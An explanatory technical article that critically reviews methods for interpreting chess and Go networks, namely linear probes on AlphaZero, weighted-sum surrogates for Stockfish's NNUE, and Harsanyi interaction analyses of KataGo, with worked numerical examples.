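The board completely determines an engine term, so the highest possible r² is 1. If piece counts alone predicted Stockfish's total with an r² of 0.50, a probe with an r² of 0.75 would explain half of the remaining variance. If they predicted it with an r² of 0.70, the same probe would explain only a sixth. Piece counts could well predict much of the total, since material accounted for more than half of the variance in Pálsson and Björnsson's data. The AlphaZero study controls for this by also probing the input, because piece counts are weighted sums of the input. The rise in r² from the input to block 10 is therefore better evidence of learned computation than the final r².

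Decodability did not level off for several concepts. The preprint reports that Stockfish's threats and imbalance scores and the difference in the number of pieces were most decodable in early blocks and less so in later ones. Some of the researchers' own concepts about pawns were not decodable at any depth or stage of training. As AlphaZero improved, its activations first became better predictors of Stockfish's threats score and then worse ones. After about 100,000 training steps, Stockfish's material score also became harder to predict from the later blocks.

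When r² falls between two blocks, the later block may have discarded the concept or may encode it nonlinearly. Every block is a function of the input, so it cannot contain information about the board that the input lacks, but it can make that information easier or harder to extract. McGrath and colleagues interpret r² as a measure of how much information is accessible using only linear functions. A fall therefore doesn't mean that AlphaZero never computed the concept. It also cannot come from the choice of positions, because the floor and ceiling are the same for every block.

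A network can also play well when a seemingly basic concept is hard to decode. Hammersborg and Strümke found that their 4 × 5 network drew almost all its games, which is the result of best play on that board. But their probes only weakly detected whether its king was in check, even though a check sharply limits the legal moves.

### Twelve positions with a queen to capture

McGrath and colleagues also examined the worst errors of their probe for Stockfish's total score. They used the probe at its most accurate point, block 10 after a million training steps, and selected the 0.05% of test positions with the largest squared errors, about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of them the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could capture Black's queen.

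When material is level and a white bishop attacks an undefended black queen, Shannon's formula gives 0 for material, although White is about to gain nine points. Stockfish's evaluation function isn't designed for such positions, because the engine's search normally plays out captures first. AlphaZero's network, by contrast, has to account for the coming capture to predict the game's result.

In the preprint, McGrath and colleagues therefore attribute these errors to a difference in how Stockfish and AlphaZero evaluate the positions, rather than to a failure to represent the score. The journal version presents the errors as possible evidence of look-ahead. On either interpretation, the activations that track Stockfish's total in ordinary positions also reflect the threatened capture.

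This explanation is plausible, but the probe's output is an estimate of Stockfish's score rather than AlphaZero's own evaluation. The 12 positions are also the extreme cases of a single test set. A stronger test would compare the probe's errors in all positions where White can capture a queen with its errors in similar positions where White cannot.

### What the choice of target assumes

The queen positions show that the target itself depends on a division between search and evaluation. Stockfish leaves captures to its search and everything else to its evaluation function, and there is no reason to expect a network without this division to reproduce the evaluation function's output exactly. The same problem arises within individual terms. McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a composite term mixes facts about the board with a judgement of their value.

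Suppose that an engine's threats term gives 50 points for an attack on a knight and 80 for an attack on a rook. Suppose also that a network has learned to value the same attacks at 20 and 100 (all figures invented):

| Attacks in the position | Engine's threats term | Network's valuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| Knight | 50 | 20 |
| Rook | 80 | 100 |
| Both | 130 | 120 |

If an early layer stores the two attacks separately, a linear probe predicts the engine's term perfectly, with an r² of 1. The probe itself supplies the weights 50 and 80, so this score is no evidence that the network values the attacks as the engine does, or even that it adds them together. If a later layer keeps only the network's own valuation, with 20 for an attack on a knight and 100 for one on a rook, r² falls to 0.88 when the four cases are equally common. Swapping the network's two values lowers it to 0.47.

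Something like this may have happened with AlphaZero's threats. Early blocks could represent attacks on individual pieces, which a linear probe can combine into Stockfish's threats term, while later blocks keep only a valuation that suits AlphaZero better. This explanation would also fit the drop in decodability as AlphaZero became stronger. The published curves can't separate it from other explanations, but probes for each kind of attack could. If the individual attacks stayed decodable in later blocks, a linear probe could still combine them into Stockfish's term, and its score would not have fallen.

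A probe can therefore test whether a term is present without assuming that the network computes a sum. If a probe for king safety does well, king safety is linearly decodable, whatever the network does with it afterwards. But a researcher who chooses Stockfish's king-safety score as the target has already decided which facts belong together and how much each one counts, and the network may group or weigh them differently. Even a high probe score doesn't establish that the groupings match, since the mismatched valuation in the table scored 0.88. McGrath and colleagues concede that no particular value of r² marks the point at which a concept is present.

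*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes how researchers tried to read the board from a network trained on sequences of Othello moves. Linear probes made many errors when the labels described each disc as black or white, but succeeded when the labels described it as belonging to the player to move or to the opponent. Garg's reanalysis of the same kind of network also shows a large gap between the two sets of labels. Both sets describe the same board, since anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate one into the other. If the researchers had stopped after the first attempt, they might have concluded that the network had no linear representation of the board.

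### Probing with other targets

More recent studies have kept much of McGrath and colleagues' method but changed what they look for. Jiao and colleagues replaced engine scores with 172 yes-or-no facts about the board, covering control of squares, the safety of kings and queens, tactical patterns and structure. A program can determine each fact from the position, so the labels don't depend on how many points an engine's programmers thought a threat was worth. The probes' average accuracy was about 96% after both of Maia-2's transformer blocks. For the typical fact, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 rating settings was just over half a percentage point.

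The 96% is hard to judge without knowing how well simple guesses would do. The stability across ratings is easier to interpret because the researchers used the same positions at every setting, so simple guesses would do equally well at each. Maia-2's encoding of these facts hardly changed with the rating, although its choice of move changed sharply. But the facts concern only the current board, and Jiao and colleagues leave multi-move plans and long-term positional judgements to future work.

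In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used labels from human experts. They probed a 270-million-parameter transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search, on 1,500 expert-selected positions illustrating strategic ideas such as knight outposts and control of the centre. Their best probes reached about 80–85% accuracy in the early layers, but accuracy fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. Threats in AlphaZero also become harder to decode in late layers. The experts' labels did not depend on an engine formula, so Stockfish's choice of weights cannot be the only reason for this pattern, although the experts' labels involve judgement too.

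Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards "alien" representations and that the model relies on memorized patterns. They based the second claim on Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting order of the back-rank pieces. A probe trained on standard positions recognized knight outposts with 84% accuracy in standard chess but only 72% in Chess960. Some of that drop may come from the probe rather than the model. Probes trained on Chess960 alone did no better on outposts, but they had only 240 training positions, 40 for each concept, while each layer has 1,024 activations per token. The results are therefore better evidence that these probes transfer poorly than that the network has only memorized patterns.

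Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, kept Stockfish 8's terms but did not look for them in the activations. They studied the move-choosing part of Lc0's network and worked out which moves it would prefer if its calculation stopped after a given layer. For each layer they then calculated how much a move chosen with those probabilities would change an engine term on average:

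preference = Σ (probability of the move) · (term after the move − term before it)

If a layer gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 to moves that change king safety by +10, −20 and 0, its preference is 5 − 6 + 0 = −1, so its choices slightly reduce the player's king safety on average. Sandmann and colleagues found that early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the enemy king. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's king and reducing the opponent's threats.

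This method uses the engine's formula only to describe the chosen moves, so it does not assume that the network has a separate variable for king safety or adds terms together. But it gives no direct evidence about what the network computes. A capture can both remove a threat and make the king safer, so a layer that favours one of these may appear to favour both. Sandmann and colleagues describe the terms as proxies and think that the network probably encodes features that do not map cleanly onto them. They used Stockfish 8, a version from 2016, to make their results comparable with earlier work. McGrath and colleagues had chosen it for a similar reason, so its continued use does not show that its terms suit neural networks especially well.

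*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, also published in *PNAS*, starts from the network instead. It defines a concept as a vector, or direction, in AlphaZero's internal representation. The researchers searched for directions that underlie a sequence of moves, looked for ones that went beyond human knowledge, and taught the resulting concepts to four top grandmasters. The network's representation determines the boundaries between concepts, so the researchers avoid imposing an engine's divisions. But a direction found this way has no name, so a researcher who wants to know whether AlphaZero represents mobility would still have to define mobility and compare the direction with that definition.

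## The view that a learned value is not a sum of engine terms

Probing a network doesn't show how it combines what it represents. A surrogate model, by contrast, has to specify a combination, because it is a simple formula fitted to imitate the network's output from chosen concepts. Researchers have usually chosen a weighted sum of engine terms. If even the best weighted sum imitates the output badly, engine terms may be a poor description of what the network has learned.

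There are good reasons to expect a sum of engine terms to fit a learned value poorly. Engines handle pending captures through search rather than through these terms, but a network's value has to account for them. Programmers also preferred terms that they could name, compute quickly and tune, but the quantities a network learns don't have to meet these conditions.

The skill AlphaZero gained during training is also hard to express in fixed terms. McGrath and colleagues gave the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik random samples of 100 games between successive versions of the program. He thought the version from 128,000 training steps was much better than the one from 64,000 at judging which attacks would succeed. The later version could sometimes accept a sacrifice, defend well and win with the extra material. If Stockfish gives a sound attack and an unsound one the same king-safety score,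 no weight on that score can separate them, though a sum with a better king-safety term could.

The view therefore contains two claims that need different evidence. The first is that the network's features differ from the engine's terms. The second is that the network combines its features, whatever they are, in ways that a sum cannot reproduce.

### A weighted sum fitted to AlphaZero

McGrath and colleagues fitted the following formula to AlphaZero's value output:

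predicted value = tanh( w1·c1 + w2·c2 + … + b )

The c's are concepts, and the fit determines the weights w and the constant b. The tanh matches the last step of AlphaZero's value head, so the formula is additive only before that step. The researchers fitted the formula to 100,000 positions and repeated the fit for versions of the network saved during training.

Their first set of concepts was the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens, in positions where at least one of these differed. After 128,000 training steps, the weights had settled close to the textbook values that Shannon used.

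The second set consisted of six Stockfish 8 terms, each divided by its standard deviation to make the weights comparable. The weight on material rose first, at about 16,000 steps, followed by those on king safety, threats and mobility from 32,000 steps. The weight on space rose late and stayed low, and imbalance ended with a negative weight near zero.

Where the preprint presents this method, McGrath and colleagues give the weights but no r² or average error. Weights alone can't show that a value is additive, because every function has a best-fitting weighted sum. Suppose, with invented figures, that a network values a bishop at 2 pawns in blocked positions and 4 in open ones, and that both kinds are equally common. A least-squares fit gives the bishop its textbook value of 3 pawns but is off by one pawn in every position. The AlphaZero weights are good evidence that the network values pieces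 conventionally on average, but little evidence of how it values them in individual positions.

The choice of error measure suggests that the formula fit the network only loosely. McGrath and colleagues minimized the average absolute error because minimizing squared error systematically produced piece weights that were too low. If the formula had matched the network closely, both measures would have given nearly the same weights. Positions where a player is a queen ahead but about to lose it could cause the difference, since squaring gives large errors more influence.

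The result for imbalance is also ambiguous. Stockfish calculates that term from piece counts, which largely determine material too, so the fit can shift weight between the two terms.

### Thirteen terms fitted to Stockfish's network

In *Unveiling Concepts Learned by a World-Class Chess-Playing Agent*, Pálsson and Björnsson reported how well a weighted sum of handcrafted evaluation terms fits NNUE's score. Stockfish 14.1 contained both NNUE and the handcrafted evaluation, so they could compute both scores and all thirteen terms for the same position. They drew 100,000 positions at random from a dataset generated by Lc0 and fitted the sum by least squares.

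The main reason for choosing a linear surrogate was that the handcrafted terms add up to the handcrafted evaluation by design. Their sum is therefore a natural basis for comparing the two evaluations, but this gives no reason to expect NNUE to have the same form.

The thirteen terms explained less than 50% of the variance in NNUE's score. The fitted weights differed most from the handcrafted ones for Winnable, Space and King safety, all of which counted for less in NNUE.

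Pálsson and Björnsson then estimated each term's Shapley value by adding the terms to the formula one at a time, in many random orders, and averaging the rise in r² that each term brought. The last column below is calculated from their figures and gives each term's share of the NNUE total:

| Term | Handcrafted evaluation | NNUE | Share of NNUE total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 0.573 | 0.412 | 55% |
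| Winnable | 0.147 | 0.187 | 25% |
| King safety | 0.086 | 0.019 | 2.5% |
| Imbalance | 0.076 | 0.040 | 5.3% |
| Passed pawns | 0.045 | 0.055 | 7.3% |
| Mobility | 0.035 | 0.023 | 3.1% |
| Threats | 0.012 | 0.004 | 0.5% |
| Space | 0.008 | 0.002 | 0.3% |
| Pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens | 0.018 | 0.007 | 0.9% |
| Total | 1.000 | 0.749 | |

The NNUE total of 0.749 conflicts with the reported fit of less than 50%. As an invented example, suppose that material alone gives an r² of 0.40, mobility alone gives 0.10, and both together give 0.48. If material is added first, r² rises by 0.40 and then by 0.08. If mobility is added first, it rises by 0.10 and then by 0.38. The rises total 0.48 in either order, so the Shapley values must add up to the r² of the full formula. The handcrafted column, which totals 1.000, is consistent with this rule.

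Rounding can account for less than 0.01 of the gap. Pálsson's doctoral thesis, *Explaining Intelligent Game-Playing Agents* (2024), repeats the table and gives the explained share as "approximately 50%". The two figures may come from different sets of positions or different treatments of extreme scores, or one of them may be wrong. Until someone reruns the analysis, the share of NNUE's score that the terms do not explain could be a quarter or a half.

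The conflict affects some conclusions more than others. Pálsson and Björnsson concluded that NNUE puts less weight on material than the handcrafted evaluation does. But material makes up 55% of what the terms explain in NNUE and 57% in the handcrafted score, so most of the difference arises because the terms fit NNUE less well overall. King safety's share still drops, from 8.6% in the handcrafted score to 2.5% in NNUE.

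Winnable complicates the comparison because it depends on the total of the other terms, so a weighted sum that includes it already contains an interaction. Winnable's large share suggests that NNUE also gives lower values to leads in endings that are hard to win. If so, the thirteen-term formula fits as well as it does partly because it is not a plain sum.

### King safety in NNUE

Pálsson and Björnsson trained linear probes on NNUE's input and on its first-layer activations to find out whether the network represents the terms internally. They did not probe the later layers because those compress the information heavily and come in eight versions for different numbers of pieces. Every term they probed was easier to predict from the activations than from the input. The r² for Winnable rose more than fourfold, while the r² for Space barely rose. Material scored highest, and King safety and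 Threats scored lowest.

They took the rise as a sign that NNUE learns to represent these terms. However, the first layer only adds up learned numbers, so a weighted sum of its outputs is still a weighted sum of the inputs. The probe's better score after this layer must come from the clipping that follows, or from the probe having far fewer weights to learn than it does on the tens of thousands of inputs. Probing an untrained network would have shown how much of the rise depends on training.

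Pálsson and Björnsson also grouped the positions by the number of pieces. Material was easy to decode at every piece count. Winnable and passed pawns became easier to decode as pieces left the board. King safety and threats were hard to decode overall, but somewhat easier with many pieces on the board and with only five to eight.

Finally, they manually inspected positions where the two evaluations disagreed about which side had a clear advantage. NNUE seemed better at judging threats that take several moves to carry out, such as forks, mating attacks and pawns about to promote. In one example, Black wins by promoting a pawn with check, and NNUE's score reflects this without any search. The handcrafted evaluation often overestimated the danger when a queen or rook could attack the king immediately.

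They concluded from this that NNUE understands king safety but has found a different and more effective way of evaluating it. The evidence for a difference is fairly strong, since the fitted weight, the Shapley value and the probes all support it. The evidence that NNUE has its own measure of king safety is weaker, because it rests on positions chosen because the two evaluations disagreed, with no count of how often each was right. NNUE could also get such positions right by recognizing particular forks and mating patterns, without a general measure of the king's safety. Comparing both evaluations with a deep search, in every position where Stockfish's danger number is high, would at least show which one evaluates attacks more accurately.

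### Why a weighted sum can fit badly

A poor fit has several possible causes, and most of them are compatible with an additive value.

The network's version of a term may differ from the engine's. If NNUE's version of king safety depends on different facts from Stockfish's, Stockfish's king safety score will predict NNUE's output badly, but a sum that includes NNUE's version could fit perfectly. Pálsson and Björnsson give this kind of explanation for king safety.

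The terms may also lack information that the network uses. Stockfish's king safety term counts available checks but does not work out whether any of them is mate. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's activations predict with high accuracy whether the opponent threatens mate, and that the accuracy rises throughout the network. They suggested that learning to choose moves had taught AlphaZero to look ahead for such threats. Pálsson and Björnsson pointed out that NNUE also detects threats, although it outputs only an evaluation. In both cases, a sum might fit well if it included a term for each kind of threat. Testing only quiet positions would also reduce the problem.

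A third possible cause is the output scale. If NNUE's score grows more slowly than the handcrafted one when a side is far ahead, a linear fit will be inaccurate in lopsided positions, where squared errors are largest. McGrath and colleagues allowed for the scale with a tanh, whereas Pálsson and Björnsson fitted the scores directly.

Interactions between terms are the only cause that counts against the additive form itself, because no weights or curves for the separate terms can reproduce them.

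### A test that separates the causes

A researcher can tell these causes apart by fitting four increasingly flexible models to the same network, using the same terms t1 to tn:

1. Linear: b + w1·t1 + w2·t2 + …
2. Curves: b + f1(t1) + f2(t2) + …, where each f can have any shape.
3. Pairs: the curves plus a function of every pair of terms, such as f12(t1, t2).
4. Unrestricted: any function of all the terms together, for example a large neural network.

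Each model's score is its r² on positions kept out of the fit. If curves score higher than straight lines, the network responds nonlinearly to at least one term, which is still additive. Further gains from pairs and from the unrestricted model suggest interactions between terms. Any variation that the unrestricted model misses depends on information that the terms don't contain. The researcher would first undo any final squashing, such as AlphaZero's tanh, to allow for the output scale.

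This example uses two invented networks and two terms, material and White's attack. White is level in material half the time and ahead the other half. The attack has strength 0, 1 or 2 with equal frequency, regardless of material.

- Network A outputs 12 if White is ahead and the attack has strength 2. Otherwise it outputs 0.
- Network B adds 4 if White is ahead, 6 if the attack has strength 2, and 6 if White has a fork. White has a fork in a third of all positions, regardless of the two terms, and neither term records it.

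In both networks the variance of the output is 20. Being ahead raises the average output by 4, which accounts for 4 of the 20. Compared with no attack, an attack of strength 1 raises the average by 0 and one of strength 2 raises it by 6. This accounts for another 8, of which a straight line captures 6. The remaining 8 come from the interaction in network A and from the fork in network B. The four models would therefore score as follows:

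| Model | r² for network A | r² for network B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Curves | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Pairs | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Unrestricted | 1.00 | 0.60 |

With only two terms, the pairs model can fit any function of them. The linear fit doesn't show that network B is a plain sum and network A is not. Changing the output scale doesn't make A additive, because A has only two output values and any rescaling that keeps them distinct leaves the same pattern.

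Real terms are correlated, which makes the later steps harder to interpret. If forks were more common when White was both ahead and attacking, that combination would act as a proxy for forks in the pairs model, and network B would seem to have an interaction. Repeating the test with finer concepts added, such as forks themselves, would show whether the interaction remains.

Pálsson and Björnsson used only the linear step in their study of NNUE, and McGrath and colleagues used the same step inside a tanh, so neither result shows how much of the misfit comes from interactions. Elsewhere in his thesis, Pálsson used a flexible surrogate based on decision trees for a network that plays the board game Breakthrough. He used it to predict how much importance various explanation methods assign to each piece rather than to predict the network's evaluation. The same kind of model could serve as the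 unrestricted step for NNUE.

### The additive path inside NNUE

One part of NNUE is additive by construction. In Stockfish 14.1, the network's score has the form:

score = P + N

P is a sum of learned numbers, one for each piece on its square, given a king's position. These numbers go straight to the output after a single linear layer. N is the output of the layers that clip their values, which means they can produce interactions.

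P can reproduce Stockfish's Material term, apart from the blending by game phase. It can also cover part of King safety by rewarding pawns that stand in front of their own king. It can't compute mobility, because the number of squares a rook attacks depends on which other pieces stand in its way. Any contribution from mobility must therefore come through N, unless P roughly approximates it, for example with a bonus for squares where rooks tend to be mobile.

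The design of N also builds in a dependence on the number of pieces. The network chooses one of eight sets of later layers by this rule, with fractions dropped:

set = (number of pieces − 1) / 4

A position with 29 pieces uses set 7. A capture leaves 28, so the network switches to set 6, whose weights can give everything else on the board a different value. The handcrafted evaluation has a similar effect when it blends middlegame and endgame scores, but the blend changes gradually.

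The architecture permits interactions but doesn't determine how large they are. Training could have left N small in most positions, or nearly additive. Since the program computes P and N separately, a researcher could record both and measure how much of the variation in the score comes from each. If N were large, the researcher would still need the four-step test, because a nonlinear network can learn a nearly additive function.

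These details apply to Stockfish 14.1. According to Pálsson, Stockfish 16.1 uses two networks. Version 18 added inputs that mark pieces under threat, so its first layer directly receives some relations between pieces that 14.1 had to compute from their squares. These relations are more fine-grained than the old Threats term. A linear fit to a recent version could therefore give quite different results.

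### Knowledge outside the engine's vocabulary

Some of what a network knows may have no counterpart among the engine terms, or even in human chess. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues searched AlphaZero for such knowledge in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the preprint of the *PNAS* study on concept discovery. They kept a candidate concept only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions and then find the stronger version's moves in new ones. This test removed 97.6% of the candidates, and a test of novelty removed 27.1% of the rest.

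For evidence that AlphaZero's games contain something new, they compared activations from 17,184 positions in its own games with activations from the same number in human games. In each part of the network they counted the independent directions that the activations span:

| Part of the network | Human games | AlphaZero's games | Maximum possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 730 | 728 | 7,616 |
| Last layer before the heads | 7,857 | 8,269 | 16,384 |
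| Policy head | 6,544 | 6,771 | 16,384 |
| Value head, first layer | 64 | 64 | 64 |
| Value head, second layer | 86 | 88 | 256 |

AlphaZero's games span about 5% more directions in the last layer before the heads and 3% more in the policy head, although the inputs span almost the same number. The counts are almost equal in the value head, and they could not differ in its first layer because both are at the maximum. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence of new knowledge about choosing moves than about evaluating positions. The counts include directions along which the activations barely vary, so 412 extra directions don't amount to 412 new concepts.

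Schut and colleagues also tested how well directions in AlphaZero's network capture known concepts. For each concept, they looked for a direction along which positions with the concept score higher than positions without it. For the presence of particular pieces, this ordering held in 99% of test comparisons in the last layer before the heads and 95% in the second layer of the value head. For Stockfish's terms, it held in 76% and 73%. An arbitrary direction would get about 50%. Stockfish's terms therefore matched AlphaZero's representation only loosely before the value head, and only slightly less well inside it.

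Directions for individual pieces worked less well in the value head than in the policy head when they were learned from few examples. The researchers speculated that the value head merges simple concepts, for instance by representing bishops and knights together as light pieces. Such a network would use different terms from the engine's, but it could still add them up.

The newly discovered concepts suggest interactions more strongly. According to Schut and colleagues, they often combine familiar ideas in ways that depart from traditional principles. In one position, most players would continue a kingside attack by capturing with a rook, but AlphaZero moves its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. AlphaZero chose this move partly by search, so the example doesn't show how the value network alone evaluates the attack against the regrouping.

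Lomasov and colleagues base a broader claim about deep layers on the fall in probe accuracy from early to late layers of a chess transformer. They found this fall with three kinds of probe, including a small neural network that reads the whole layer and could in principle detect nonlinear encodings. However, that probe reached only 57–67% accuracy on standard positions, while their sparse linear probe reached 77–86%. The neural network probably had too few training examples, so its results can't show whether the concepts disappear or are just encoded nonlinearly.

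The transformer in their study also outputs probabilities for moves rather than a value for the position, and its late layers prepare that output. Even in a value network, if the terms became harder to decode, that would not be evidence against a sum, because adding terms together also makes them harder to decode separately.

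## The view that a learned value splits into interactions between pieces

Even if no sum of engine terms reproduces a network's value, the value may split into simpler parts. A researcher can look for these parts by removing pieces, running the network again, and recording which sets of pieces affect the value only when all of them are present. The researcher doesn't have to assume in advance that king safety, for example, is one of the parts.

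The bonus of 0.5 for White's two bishops is a combination of this kind. In 1963 John Harsanyi published a formula that extends the same subtraction to sets of any size. *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives* (Ren, Gao and colleagues, 2023) uses the formula to describe the outputs of neural networks.

### Joint effects of three stones

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a board to surround territory. Let v(T) be a network's score for White when only the stones in the set T remain on the board. The Harsanyi interaction of a set S is:

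I(S) = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} · v(T)

Here |S| is the number of stones in S. The score with all of S on the board has a plus sign, the scores with one stone missing have a minus sign, those with two missing have a plus sign again, and so on down to the empty set.

The scores below come from a three-player game in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects* (2024), with stones A, B and C in place of the players:

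| Stones on the board | Score | Interaction of this set |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | |
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 0 | 0 |
| A and B | 5 | 3 |
| A and C | 6 | 6 |
| B and C | 7 | 5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | −6 |

For A and B, the interaction is 5 − 0 − 2 + 0 = 3. For all three stones, it is 10 − (5 + 6 + 7) + (0 + 2 + 0) − 0 = −6. The interactions add up to the full score, 2 + 3 + 6 + 5 − 6 = 10, and the same holds for any subset of the stones. With only B and C present, the sum is 2 + 0 + 5 = 7. If the score were additive over stones, every interaction between two or more of them would be zero.

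As with the bishop pair, a value that depends on interactions between pieces could still be a sum of larger parts. For example, a Go network could capture interactions between stones and still add up quantities such as the territory in each part of the board.

### Shapley values and removal values

A Shapley value gives each stone a single number instead of listing the joint effects. Zheng, Deng and Zhang (2023), in *Towards Attributions of Input Variables in a Coalition*, prove that it divides every interaction equally among the stones involved:

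φ(i) = Σ_{S containing i} I(S) / |S|

Stone A gets half of 3, half of 6 and a third of −6, which comes to 2.5. A simpler measure is the amount by which the score drops when someone takes the stone off the full board:

| Stone | Shapley value | Drop on removal |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.5 | 3 |
| B | 4 | 4 |
| C | 3.5 | 5 |
| Sum | 10 | 12 |

The Shapley values add up to the score, but the removal values do not. Removing a stone destroys every interaction it is part of, so the sum of the removal values includes each two-stone interaction twice and the three-stone interaction three times: 2 + 2 · (3 + 6 + 5) − 3 · 6 = 12.

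Shapley values add up for any function, so they can't show whether a network is additive. A network that always gave 2.5 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for C would have no interactions but the same Shapley values on the full board.

### Interactions in KataGo's value network

*Explaining AlphaGo* (Ling, Ma and colleagues, 2019) studied how input units act together in AlphaGo Zero. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2023) looked for Harsanyi interactions in KataGo, a free Go program that has beaten top human players. The later study converted the network's probability that White wins to log-odds.

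Zhou and colleagues had KataGo play against itself to produce board positions. Because the number of subsets doubles with each added stone, they chose only ten stones on each board, five white and five black, which have 2^10 = 1,024 subsets. They left all the other stones in place as a fixed background.

A Harsanyi interaction is an AND relationship, because it takes effect only when all its stones are present. Zhou and colleagues added OR interactions, which take effect when at least one of the stones is present. Suppose any one of ten stones is enough to save a white group, and saving the group adds 2 to the score. A single OR interaction describes this rule, while AND interactions alone would require all 1,023 non-empty sets of the ten stones, with +2 for each set that has an odd number of stones and −2 for each that has an even number.

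The score of each board is then the sum of an AND part and an OR part, and there are infinitely many ways to divide it. Zhou and colleagues used an optimizer to look for the division with the smallest total:

Σ |I_and(S)| + Σ |I_or(S)|

This sparsity penalty favours a short list of large effects over a long list of small ones.

The optimizer could also adjust each of the 1,024 scores by up to 0.38, because the alternating sum magnifies noise. If every score has an independent error of about 0.1, a ten-stone interaction has an error of about 3.2. An adjustment of 0.38 in log-odds is large enough to raise a 50% chance of winning to 59%. Zhou and colleagues set this limit at 1% of the average size of the strongest interactions before the optimization, which implies that those interactions averaged about 38. A 99.9% chance of winning is only 6.9 in log-odds, so interactions of that size must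 largely cancel each other out.

After the optimization, 80–85% of the interactions were negligible. But most of the rest involved many stones, and Zhou and colleagues wanted simple shapes that recur from game to game. In one illustration, three-stone interactions from one board also occurred on another, but an eight-stone interaction did not.

They traced the problem to the removed stones. Players alternate moves, so KataGo learned from boards with similar numbers of black and white stones, but removing stones can leave up to five more of one colour than the other. As this imbalance grew, the average log-odds levelled off. A curve that levels off creates interactions among many stones, as the AND description of the OR rule does.

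To correct for this, they subtracted a learned number from each score:

u(T) = v(T) − a_k

Here k is the number of chosen white stones minus the number of chosen black stones, so there are eleven such numbers for each board. With the correction, interactions among many stones became much weaker. Across 50 boards, more than 90% of interactions were small, and about 100 to 250 were usually enough to describe a board.

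The correction makes sense if the levelling off is a side effect of unnatural boards. But the network's actual output includes a_k, which depends on all ten stones at once. A complete description therefore needs both the list of mostly simple interactions and a curve for the stone count, and the curve contains some of the complexity that the correction removed from the list.

### How much the sparsity shows

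Any function of ten stones can be written as a sum of interactions, because the formula converts 1,024 scores, one for each subset of the stones, into 1,024 interactions. The view is therefore informative about KataGo only if a small number of interactions can account for the scores.

The figure of 80–85% is less striking than it looks, because about half the effects can be zero even if the scores are random numbers. Measured from the board without the ten stones, the method has 2,046 effects to explain 1,023 scores, with one AND and one OR effect for each set. For any scores, some solution with the smallest possible total uses at most 1,023 effects. The noise allowance and the threshold for a salient interaction shorten the list further. Zhou and colleagues set that threshold at 15% of the largest interaction, while Ren and colleagues used 5%.

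Running the same procedure on an untrained network, or on scores shuffled between boards, would show how much of the sparsity comes from training. Zhou and colleagues report no such control. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) compares a learned split into AND and OR interactions with the original Harsanyi interactions and finds that the learned split is sparser, so the length of the list depends partly on the method.

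A list of 100 to 250 interactions that accurately reproduced the 1,024 separate scores would still be much shorter than listing the scores themselves. Zhou and colleagues compared the network's scores with sums of interactions on all the reduced boards and found a close match. However, their formula for these sums includes every interaction, and the full set reproduces the scores by construction, apart from the small adjustments. A match using only the salient interactions would be better evidence that the shorter list is accurate.

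There is also a theoretical argument for sparsity. Ren and colleagues prove that a network has relatively few salient interactions if three conditions hold:

- Interactions above a certain size are zero.
- The average output rises as more of the input becomes visible.
- The output doesn't fall too far when part of the input is hidden.

These conditions suit a classifier. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) restates the second one as a condition on classification confidence, which would normally grow as more of an image or text becomes visible. A Go score can rise or fall as stones are added. If the ten chosen stones together favour Black, White's score is lower with all of them on the board than with none, and the second condition fails. Black's score would be higher with all ten than with none, but the average could still rise and fall in between.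 The first condition is doubtful too, since the original extraction found mostly interactions among many stones. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to check whether KataGo meets the conditions, so they measured sparsity directly.

### The comparison with professional players

Even 100 interactions are too many for a player to learn from, so Zhou and colleagues looked at groups of stones that appear together in many of them. With guidance from professional players, they marked 50 such groups, which they call coalitions. They scored each group T using a formula from Zheng and colleagues:

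φ(T) = Σ_{S containing T} (|T| / |S|) · I(S)

The professionals then compared some of these scores with their own understanding of the positions. In one game, a group's score fell when another white stone joined it. Zhou and colleagues concluded that the extra stone was a low-value move, and the players agreed. In a second game, the players couldn't explain why one group of three stones scored +1.00, in White's favour, while another that shared two of the same stones scored −1.15. In another game, a black stone seemed to have little value based on the scores, but the players considered it valuable.

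The three-stone example shows why such scores are hard to interpret. Stone A raises White's score by 3 whenever B is on the board, whether or not C is there. But B alone has a score of 4, while the group of A and B has a score of 3 + (2/3) · (−6) = −1, so the same reasoning would make A a low-value stone. The group's score is low because the formula leaves out every interaction that involves only one of the two stones. Zheng and colleagues say these omissions are why a group's score differs from the sum of its members' Shapley values (6.5 here).

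An unexpected score could therefore reflect knowledge the players lack or come from the formula. The agreements are also weak evidence, because the players were co-authors, they interpreted the scores after seeing them, and the study doesn't report how many of the 50 groups matched their judgement. A fairer test would have professionals rank the stones before seeing any scores. Zheng and colleagues also applied their method to Go and report that the results agree with players' understanding.

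### Removing pieces in chess

For several years, Stockfish could print what its developers called "derived piece values". Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20210619-0957* (2021) reproduces the commit that introduced them. The program removes one piece, evaluates the position again with NNUE, puts the piece back, and records the difference. It skips the kings. These are some of the values for the example in the commit message, in pawns, with positive numbers in White's favour:

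| Piece | Derived value |
|---|---|
| White queen | +12.4 |
| Black queen | −5.04 |
| Black knight | −4.82 |
| Black pawn on h4 | +1.17 |
| Sum over all 23 pieces | +16.19 |
| NNUE's evaluation of the position | +1.54 |

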